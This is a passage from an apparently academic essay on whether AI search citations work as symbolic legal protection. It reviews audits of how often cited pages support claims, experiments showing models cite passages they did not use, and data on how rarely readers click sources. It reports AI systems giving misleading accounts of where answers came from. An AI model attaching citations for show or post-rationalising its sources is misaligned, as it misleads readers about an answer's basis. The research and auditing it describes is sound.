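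This difference could affect when courts defer. In the federal discrimination rulings that Edelman and her colleagues analysed, judges were most likely to defer to an employer's structures when plaintiffs had little clout or when the case turned on something about the employer that the court couldn't observe directly. If judges in AI cases behave similarly, they would probably seldom defer on whether a page contains a given date, since they can read the page. They would probably defer more on whether the provider built its system with care, because the evidence is technical and most of it belongs to the provider.

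The evidence for the condition about intermediaries is thin. AI companies have in-house lawyers and outside law firms, and consultants and insurers also have opinions on how to limit legal risk. Benesch, for example, has told its readers that a disclaimer counted in OpenAI's favour, which is close to the kind of advice Edelman describes. But nobody seems to have studied whether lawyers recommend links as a legal protection, and engineers and designers may have influenced citations more than lawyers have. Employment law had a large profession that turned the statute into company procedures, and AI search may be developing one too.

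AI citations fit the theory less neatly than the financial institutions Krawiec discusses. The law is ambiguous where courts assess care, and intermediaries exist, but the outcome is unusually easy to measure.

### Anyone can open the link

That last point is also the main objection to treating citations as symbols. An outsider can't easily test a grievance procedure, because the employer holds the records and nobody knows how a fair procedure would have decided each complaint, but anyone can test a citation by reading the source. In the bridge example, a reader can open page F without Google's permission or a lawyer and see that the repairs took place in 2017, not 2019.

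Meyer and Rowan's own theory supports the objection. They put organisations on a continuum from those whose output is easy to evaluate to those whose output is hard to judge. When output is easy to evaluate, markets often develop, consumers gain rights to inspect it, and efficiency tends to decide who succeeds. Organisations whose output is hard to judge depend more on confidence to survive. Customers and governments can inspect every car and discredit a bad one, but legal action "cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate". A cited sentence seems much closer to the car in how easily it can be evaluated.

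A false citation may be worse for the provider than no citation. It shows that the system linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and perhaps had the page's text available when it wrote the answer. A plaintiff's lawyer could use this as strong evidence of carelessness. On this view, liability should make providers wary of adding links they haven't checked.

But a symbol that people can test still works as a symbol if few of them test it. An investor can read the econometric analysis, and anyone in the building can see whether people are smoking under the sign. Meyer and Rowan thought both worked as symbols anyway, because outsiders tend not to inspect what looks proper. If most readers rarely open the sources, a question a later section considers, a bad link can reassure them as much as a good one.

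Suppose a provider gives a billion answers with one link each, 30% of the links don't support the text, and one reader in a hundred opens the link. A given reader then has a 0.3% chance of discovering a bad citation, so the display works on nearly everyone. Across a billion answers, though, readers would still make 3 million such discoveries, and a researcher who checked 400 randomly chosen citations could estimate the failure rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The fault can be found, but each of the 3 million readers has found only one mistake, has probably lost nothing by it, and has no reason to tell anyone. The researcher's estimate matters only if buyers, regulators or courts act on it.

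The reply is weaker in a lawsuit, where at least one side is paying somebody to open the link. A judge who opened it would not be deferring to a symbol. A link to a page that contradicts the answer would damage the provider's claim to have taken care, but it could also help the provider argue that the reader should have checked, since one click would have revealed the mistake. The provider couldn't make that argument if the page repeated the error, because opening it wouldn't have helped the reader. The objection therefore shows that citations shouldn't be treated exactly like grievance procedures, but it doesn't rule out courts giving providers credit for links that don't support their answers.

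### When a symbol begins to work

Symbolic structures aren't always empty. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), the legal scholar Catherine Albiston asks when they might be effective, how power affects which symbols become established, and whether legal reforms can limit endogeneity. She presents these as open research questions, and studies of formal compliance in other fields, which come later, answer some of them.

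Meyer and Rowan insist that confidence in a ceremonial structure is not fraudulent, because people who publicly commit to it often work backstage to make it function. This could happen with citations. A company that advertises sourced answers has to employ engineers to produce the sources, and some of those engineers will care whether the sources are right. Even if the company added citations for show, the engineers can use them to calculate citation precision and find out how reliable the citations are.

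Whether anyone uses that measurement to change the product depends partly on the answer to Albiston's question about power. Meyer and Rowan observed that carmakers try to influence the standards courts use to decide whether a car is good enough to spare its maker from liability. Large AI providers are in a similar position. They run the answer services, and some also sell tools for checking answers and set the terms on which other developers display sources. If they help write a legal standard for citations, they will have good reason to prefer one that counts links, because their products already show links.

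## Do the cited pages support the claims?

If providers attach citations mainly for display, the citations should do well on quick checks but poorly on those that take work. Readers can see at a glance whether an answer has links, and one click shows whether a link works and, usually, whether the page is about the right subject. To find out whether the page contains the claim, they have to read it. If providers were already checking their answers carefully, the pages would contain the claims too.

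The first large audit found that many cited pages didn't support the claims. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people compare answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat with the pages they cited. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those systems are long out of date, but it still matters that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96, in a comparison of only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources, so their sentences matched the page but didn't always fit the question. A company that tuned its product to users' ratings could therefore have made its citations worse without meaning to.

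### Working links, relevant pages, missing facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the prediction directly. The team, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, built a *deep research agent*, which runs many searches and then writes a long cited report. They ran it with 14 language models on 130 questions from two public test sets.

Ordinary software split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Each pair went through three tests. The link test checked whether the page opened. For the relevance test, a language model read up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence. For the fact test, a model compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair passed if the page supported them or was consistent with them, and failed if the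 page contradicted them, omitted them or left the matter uncertain.

| Model | Developer or type | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
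| Codex | OpenAI | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | Open-source | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-source | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
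| OSS-120B | Open-source | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 commercial models scored above 94% on links and above 80% on relevance, but only 39% to 77% on facts. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 94% of pages were on the right subject, yet fewer than half of the pairs passed the fact test. The open-source models did worse on relevance, and most of their attempts produced no properly cited report.

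OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored 39% to 59% on facts, while Anthropic's scored 52% to 77%. Onweller and colleagues suspected that a model mixes up its sources more easily when it has more of them to combine. To test this, they varied the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches, from 2 to 150 for two models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
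|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The fact score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6, while the link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. A reader would probably assume that the report based on 150 searches was better researched.

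Two features of the scoring probably exaggerate the gap between relevance and facts. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding unlinked sentences, even if the model used the page only for the last one. Those sentences are probably on the page's topic, but the page may not contain all their facts. The software also scores each link separately, so pages B and C in the bridge example, which support their sentence only together, would probably both fail. If deeper research leads a model to put more links on each sentence, this separate scoring could explain some of the fall in the second table.

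The relevance test is also shallow, since a page's first few paragraphs usually reveal its topic. Paywalls distort the results too. A page that blocks the software counts as a broken link even if a subscriber could open it, and a page that shows one paragraph and hides the rest could pass the link test but fail on facts. Fully blocked pages can't explain the low fact scores, though, because nearly all the links opened.

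A language model made the relevance and fact judgments, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of them by hand to calibrate the fact test. The main results may come from about 30 questions per model rather than 130. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and no whole number out of 130 gives those percentages. Onweller and colleagues don't say how many citations they scored at each search depth, so 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. All the results come from one agent with the team's own instructions on citation format and minimum searching, and the research products that OpenAI or Google sell might do better or worse.

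### Medical and news answers

Other researchers, using quite different methods, have also found weak support. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers with an automated tool called SourceCheckup. A model writes a question from a medical reference text, the system under test answers it, and the tool splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the cited sources. Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. An early version of the work covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The checking model agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other, so using a model as judge is less worrying here.

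*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers overall, with rates of 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The overall rate isn't directly comparable with the other figures in this section, because it includes answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from.

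Some of the citations the journalists saw seemed to be there only for show. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but don't support the claims. Perplexity listed nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

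Gemini's failures fit the prediction less well, because many were easy to see. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it used phrases like "according to Radio France" with no link or with a link to somebody else's page. The journalists began each question by asking for their own organisation's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have met this request only in its wording. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also produced some links to pages that didn't exist. A company that cared only about appearances would presumably have fixed these faults first.

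The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, so its results can be roughly compared over time. The number of answers without a direct link, most of them from Gemini, fell from 25 out of 362 to 1 out of 237. Yet the share of Gemini answers with significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%, so Gemini added links without improving its sourcing, as the display view predicts. For the other three assistants, that share fell to between 10% and 15%, with Copilot dropping from 27% to 10%, even though the BBC had switched from their paid versions to the free ones.

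### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

The *New York Times* asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews gave the correct answer to a difficult factual question. But only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the cited text. The cited text supported 67% of the individual claims.

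Oumi also compared overviews on the same 158 questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Accuracy and grounding might diverge like this if a provider worked mainly on reducing wrong answers, which most grounds for liability would encourage.

Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson objected that the questions didn't resemble real searches and that some reference answers were wrong. Wrong reference answers would affect the accuracy figure, but the support figure doesn't depend on them. Another limitation is that Oumi compared each overview only with the exact passages its links pointed to, so a fact from elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported. This standard is strict, but it is close to what a reader can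 check with reasonable effort.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked claims against the full text of the cited pages and found much better support. The study ran trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. Only 11.0% of the claims lacked support: 7.0% weren't mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other. The software couldn't read most social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

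Their method is also lenient because it counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. The median overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to look through several to find the right one.

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions from a benchmark (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Their checking software found that 47.1% of the cited statements they could score were supported by a page cited for that particular statement. The software was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this they estimated 56.7%, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

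| Questions | Overviews | What had to support the claim | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions (Oumi) | 1,609 | The exact passage behind a link | 67% |
| Trending searches | 7,491 | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Health questions from a benchmark | 3,474 | A page cited for that statement | 47%, or about 57% after correction |

The first two audits' results differ much less for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in 41.9% of overviews, close to Oumi's 39% for overviews that were also correct. Xu and colleagues split the average overview into about 13 claims, while Oumi split it into about three, so each overview in the Xu audit had many more chances to contain at least one unsupported claim. Most of a product's claims can therefore have support even if most of its overviews contain a claim without it.

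The disagreement about health is harder to explain. Health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, though the audit covered only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checking software. But in their data, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. The software isn't either, since their human coders also found no support for a third of the statements in a sample of 100.

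The deterrence argument predicts the most careful checking where a wrong answer could injure someone. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter grounding requirements to consequential topics, and their ranking fits that, but Agnoli and colleagues' results mostly don't. In the latter study, 17.6% of overviews on questions classed as high-risk had no sources, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. When overviews did cite pages, those pages supported 46% of statements on high-risk questions and 45% on low-risk ones. Question length explains part of the gap in missing sources, because overviews without sources were rarer, and less concentrated among high-risk questions, when the question was short.

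Agnoli and colleagues also found that better-supported overviews were no more accurate by doctors' standards. One possible reason is that the model doesn't rely on the pages it cites (see the next section).

### Where the errors enter

Audits of finished answers can't show how the mistakes arise. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside three open-source deep research systems, in which several language models pass text to one another. A *searcher* extracts or summarises passages from web pages, a *researcher* turns these into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's sentences with the text that model had received, to identify the mistakes it had introduced itself.

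Models made few mistakes when they handled one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracted passages were faulty, and in MS-Agent, 0.9% of single-page summaries were. But when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together, 62% of its sentences had a fault, as did 71% of the sentences in the notes from AI-Q's researcher. Trouble combining sources may explain why GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with more searches.

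The orchestrator introduced 85% of the faults in AI-Q's final reports, 53% in MS-Agent's and all of them in those of the third system, TrajectoryKit. About 31% of the faults in AI-Q were *hallucinations*, meaning content that the model's input didn't support. The rest were failures to keep track of sources, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that never had one. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, so readers couldn't check them. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and 95% of the faults in its reports were hallucinations. It often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

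Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. Adding a sentence that told the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, without lowering the overall quality of the reports. Giving the orchestrator the extracted passages instead of the researcher's notes raised recall by about the same amount and precision to 94.1%. The standard errors on recall are between three and four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than five points. A language model did the grading here too, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

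### Appearance or difficulty?

A company that optimised for appearance would produce working links to relevant pages that often don't support the text, but so would a company that tried hard to ground its answers and used imperfect technology. Search engines already return pages that exist and match the topic, so a system built on one gets working, relevant links with almost no extra work. To support every claim, the model also has to keep track of which fact came from which page while it combines dozens of passages. Hirsch and colleagues' results show that it often fails to do this.

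Some results suggest that developers could have done better. AI-Q's developers hadn't included either of the two repairs, though one was a single sentence. TrajectoryKit scored about as well as MS-Agent on overall report quality, but its citation recall was 7.1% against MS-Agent's 28.5%. A developer who looked only at the quality score would see little reason to work on the citations. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77% on facts while its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 54%, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. If technical difficulty were the only obstacle, more capable models should be getting better at this. But the differences between models are weak evidence, because each was tested on perhaps 30 questions and the newer models may have searched more.

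The difficulty of citing accurately also seems to matter a lot, since about 30% of AI-Q's claims still lacked full support even after the repairs. And a company might neglect citations because it puts its effort into correct answers, not because it cares about appearances. The changes between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 are consistent with that.

Both explanations fit these data. An audit measures what a system produces, and a company that tried to cite accurately and failed can produce the same citations as one that never tried. None of these studies compared providers that faced different legal risks.

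The effect of liability depends on which explanation is right. If providers have neglected easy repairs, a modest legal risk might get them to make those repairs. If citations fail mainly because support is hard to achieve, the same risk might lead providers to refuse more questions or rely more on warnings, at least until the technology improves. Evidence that a commercial provider knew of an easy repair and didn't make it would favour the first explanation, but the auditors worked outside the companies and couldn't see what the providers had tried.

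## Do citations show where the answer came from?

If a model answers from what it learned in training, the pages it cites may have little influence on the text. That could explain why better-supported health overviews were no more accurate in Agnoli and colleagues' audit. Comparing an answer with its sources can't show whether the sources influenced it, so researchers alter the documents, ask the same question again and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

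### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024). It used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from real users, and Wikipedia contained the answers. For each question, the system gave the model the five Wikipedia passages that seemed most relevant, each about 100 words long.

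In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the other passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage, apparently because it had looked for matching words. That passage doesn't say who played Apollo Creed, so the researchers counted the new citation as post-rationalisation.

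They planted phrases in three kinds of passage:

| Where they planted the phrase | Attempts | Phrase came back in the new answer | Model cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage fetched for some other question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

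The percentages leave out attempts in which the phrase didn't come back, because there was then no matching statement whose citations could be compared.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answer. When they gave the model only the planted passage, it produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of the flagged cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. So most planted passages weren't enough to produce the answer, but a few may have contributed to it, which would make those citations less unfaithful than they look.

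The 57% figure, the highest of the three rates, describes planted passages, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations stayed in place, and the test doesn't show whether they were faithful. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, while its conclusion correctly refers to 57% of the insertions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives 57% as a rate for "current attributed RAG systems", which a test of one model on one set of questions can't support.

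A later replication by Khan and Bhuyan, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), found lower rates. They planted four words from each answer in a retrieved passage that a 7-billion-parameter model hadn't cited for that answer. The model then cited the altered passage for about 14% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on questions about other web text. In one case, it moved its citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from an article about Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

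Part of the drop from 57% probably comes from the design of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. They allowed one citation per sentence, so the model had to replace its original source to cite the planted one, whereas Command R+ could add another citation. They also counted every attempt, including those where the model didn't repeat the phrase. They acknowledge that, in both experiments, a model told to answer from the passages may be following instructions when it cites a passage that now contains the words.

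Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents made by training the same model with rewards for correct final answers. None had more faithful citations than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but it didn't let the agents run their own searches. The reward never depended on the citations, so nothing in the training favoured faithful ones. Liability that penalises only wrong answers similarly gives a provider a reason to make answers correct, but not to make citations faithful.

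### Changing the facts

Abbas, Zia and Windridge ran a more direct test in *Cited but Unused* (2026). They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. If the model then gave the false version, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. For that largest model, the rate also rose with the implausibility of the false date, from 8.5% when it differed from the true one by two to five years to 17.6% when it differed by more than a century. These rates cover only cases where memory conflicts with the documents, so they don't show how often a model uses memory when the two agree.

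The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their answers from the passages. The citations for answers from memory were all wrong, because no passage still contained the original date. Software that checks whether a passage supports an answer did no better than chance at telling these answers from the ones based on the passages. It was poor at noticing wrong dates, which a person reading the cited passage would have seen. However, it was much smaller than the language models that Onweller and colleagues, for example, used as judges. Abbas and colleagues attribute the software's failure to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That could well happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the experiment had removed the agreeing dates.

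Legal reasoning is harder to test this way. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven models to decide cases and name the authority they relied on. Depending on the model and task, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. In one task the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their choice of holding in at most 22% of cases. However, the rest of the excerpt was unchanged and may have been enough to identify the right holding. In another task they asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights, but two articles can legitimately lead to the same verdict, so an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that the model ignored the authority.

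### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can study what makes it cite a source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made a citation more likely. The likelihood of a citation depended heavily on whether something named in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than the researchers expected.

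They also restored over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts they had identified, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. The experiment used one fairly small model and simple questions, but it suggests that a developer could make a model cite more while barely changing how it produces its answers.

An earlier method, MIRAGE, generates citations from the internal calculations instead of asking the model for them. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe two steps. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a set of probabilities. For the *i*-th token, MIRAGE calculates those probabilities with the documents and without them, and measures how far apart they are:

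*mᵢ = KL(P with documents ‖ P without documents)*.

*KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A low *mᵢ* means the documents made little difference, so MIRAGE gives that token no citation. For a token with a high *mᵢ*, MIRAGE finds the words in the documents that most increased the token's probability and cites the documents containing them.

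In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can *prevent* false alarms, but the document it cited said the code can *stop* the siren after an accidental alarm. A support checker accepted the citation, presumably because the wording was so similar. MIRAGE found that no document had much influence on the sentence, so it cited nothing.

With one model, MIRAGE scored 45.6 for citation quality, against 30.6 for the citations the model wrote itself. With another, the gap was much smaller, at 27.6 against 26.0. These scores came from the same support checker that got the alarm example wrong, and they measure correctness, not faithfulness. The main reason to think MIRAGE's citations are faithful is how it works. MIRAGE also needs full access to the model, so outsiders can't use it on products like ChatGPT.

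Abbas and colleagues later compared ten methods for telling whether an answer came from the documents. The best ones compared the model's probabilities with and without the documents, as MIRAGE's first step does. Given one answer from memory and one from the documents, the best method would tell them apart about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that this wasn't accurate enough to act on. This comparison shows whether the model could have produced a word without the documents, but even if it could, it may still have taken the word from them.

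### Citing while writing, or afterwards

Wallat and colleagues tested a model that cites as it writes because they thought it was more likely to be faithful than one that adds citations later. But adding them later can work better for a reader who wants sources to check. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on *coverage*, the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and *correctness*, a combined score for citation precision and recall. The table gives the results for the most advanced method of each type.

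| Test set | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but only the fact-checking results show a large one. On general questions, adding citations after writing the answer did better on both. They recommend this method for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most, as in strict fact-checking.

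They didn't measure faithfulness, and their recommendation conflicts with Wallat and colleagues' strict definition of it, which rules out citations from a separate search after the answer is finished. However, *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that add citations afterwards by tracing the answer through the model's internal signals, and those citations could be faithful if the tracing is accurate.

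### Sources left out and wrong passages

Models can also use a page without citing it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through the companies' developer interfaces. They split answers into claims and looked for support for each claim in the citations next to it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in search results that the answer didn't cite.

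Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the citations next to them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in uncited search results. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages, and Amani and colleagues suspect that many came from the models' memory.

The study also used a language model to score how factual the claims were, out of 5. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims averaged 3.47 if the adjacent citations supported them, 3.35 if another cited page did, 3.33 if only an uncited search result did, and 2.84 if nothing did. Scores varied much more with whether any search result supported the claim than with whether the right link was beside it. The study checked which pages supported each claim, not which ones the model used, so the model may have relied on a different page or none at all. Still, the low scores for unsupported claims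 suggest that readers would benefit from knowing which claims have no source.

Citations can also go wrong when the model has probably read the right passage. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents that average 41 pages. The model has to answer each question and mark the part of the page that contains the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but got both the answer and the evidence right on only 59.0% of questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right on 76.0%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on only 17.5%, despite scoring 85.9 for its answers. The answer score gives partial credit, so the gap between the two scores only roughly shows how often a right answer had the wrong evidence.

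Marking the wrong page or the wrong part of a page caused 35% to 52% of the failures, while imprecise marking caused at most 5%. Ma and colleagues had removed questions that a large model could answer without the documents, so the models they tested probably took most of their answers from the documents and then marked the wrong place. A reader who checked the marked passage would have found little or no support for the answer, even if it came from the documents.

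### Does it matter where the answer came from?

A correct citation seems to be enough for a reader who opens the source, as it was with the page about Berlin. People often add sources afterwards too. A doctor may remember a dose and then look up a reference for it, and a Wikipedia editor may find a source for a sentence someone else wrote years ago. People accept this as long as the source supports the text. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that requiring citations to be written with the answer could leave readers with fewer sources to check.

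Relying on the documents isn't always good either. In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter model in Abbas and colleagues' experiment gave both the false date from the passage and the true one, and noted that the source seemed wrong. It could do this only because it had learned the true date in training. A model that relied entirely on its documents would have repeated the error, with a citation that correctly showed where it came from.

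But a correct citation can still mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a system finds ten pages on a disputed question, and nine of them contradict what the model learned in training. If the system settles on its answer first and then looks for a page that supports it, it will cite the tenth. The reader opens that page, finds the claim and doesn't know the other nine exist. This can also happen with a faithful citation, because a model could read all ten pages and rely on the odd one, but looking only for support makes it much more likely.

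Faithfulness also helps to predict failures. Two systems might each answer 1,000 questions about tax thresholds with correct figures and correct links. One takes the figures from the tax authority's pages, while the other recalls them and then adds links to the same pages. An audit of citation correctness would give them identical scores. If the government then changed 100 of the thresholds, the first system would pick up the new figures from the updated pages, but the second might keep giving the old ones with links to pages that contradict them. Another audit would reveal the problem, but only after people had used the wrong figures. A test like Abbas and colleagues' could reveal it beforehand, because it deliberately changes the facts in the documents.

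The same test can help show whether a provider's sourcing process is real. If a company says that its medical chatbot answers from vetted sources, correct links alone don't show that it does. The test need not be expensive, since Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole experiment on free computing. Systems that include such testing may also perform better. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a system that screens for possible money laundering scored 0.57 for updating its explanations when evidence was removed, and a version that included checks for reliance on evidence scored 0.76.

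Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system should omit the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. Readers would then know which claims most need checking. A provider that uses links mainly to reassure people would have a reason not to do this.

Their strict definition could be unfair to a careful provider, though. Suppose a system drafts its answer from memory, checks each claim against the pages it finds and deletes any claim they don't support. Its citations would count as unfaithful because the pages didn't help to write the draft, even though they determined which claims stayed in the answer. Another system might write the same draft and attach the closest matching page to each claim, whatever the page said. Whether a provider's sourcing is real depends less on where the first draft came from than on whether the system changes or deletes claims its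 sources contradict. A tester can check this by changing the fact on the page and seeing whether the claim changes or disappears.

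## Do readers check, and does the market reward what they would find?

Ordinary readers can open a citation and read it, though they can't alter a web page to see whether an AI system notices. If enough readers checked citations, a provider whose sources didn't support its answers would lose users and have a reason to improve without a lawsuit. Whether this works depends on how often people open sources, how they react to links they don't open, and what happens after someone finds a mistake.

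### How often people open a source

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and collected the results pages for their 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked a link cited in the overview on 1% of their visits to those pages, and an ordinary search result on 8%. When the page had no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

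The 1% is approximate. Pew counted only the first three links in each overview, and it collected the pages in April, by which time some overviews may have changed. But if a page appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the overview, which could make the figure too high. Some people also open a source to read more, not to check the answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that people clicked ordinary results less often when an overview appeared, even after allowing for the length and wording of the search and for differences between people.

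Unlike that analysis, a later experiment could show that the overviews caused the drop. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview. In the revised results, which PPC Land reported, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when an overview appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it. These clicks could start anywhere on the results page, so they don't show how many people opened a cited source. But the overviews removed about two in five visits to outside pages, any of which might have contradicted the answer. People were equally satisfied with their searches in both cases, so a provider that monitors satisfaction wouldn't detect the lost visits.

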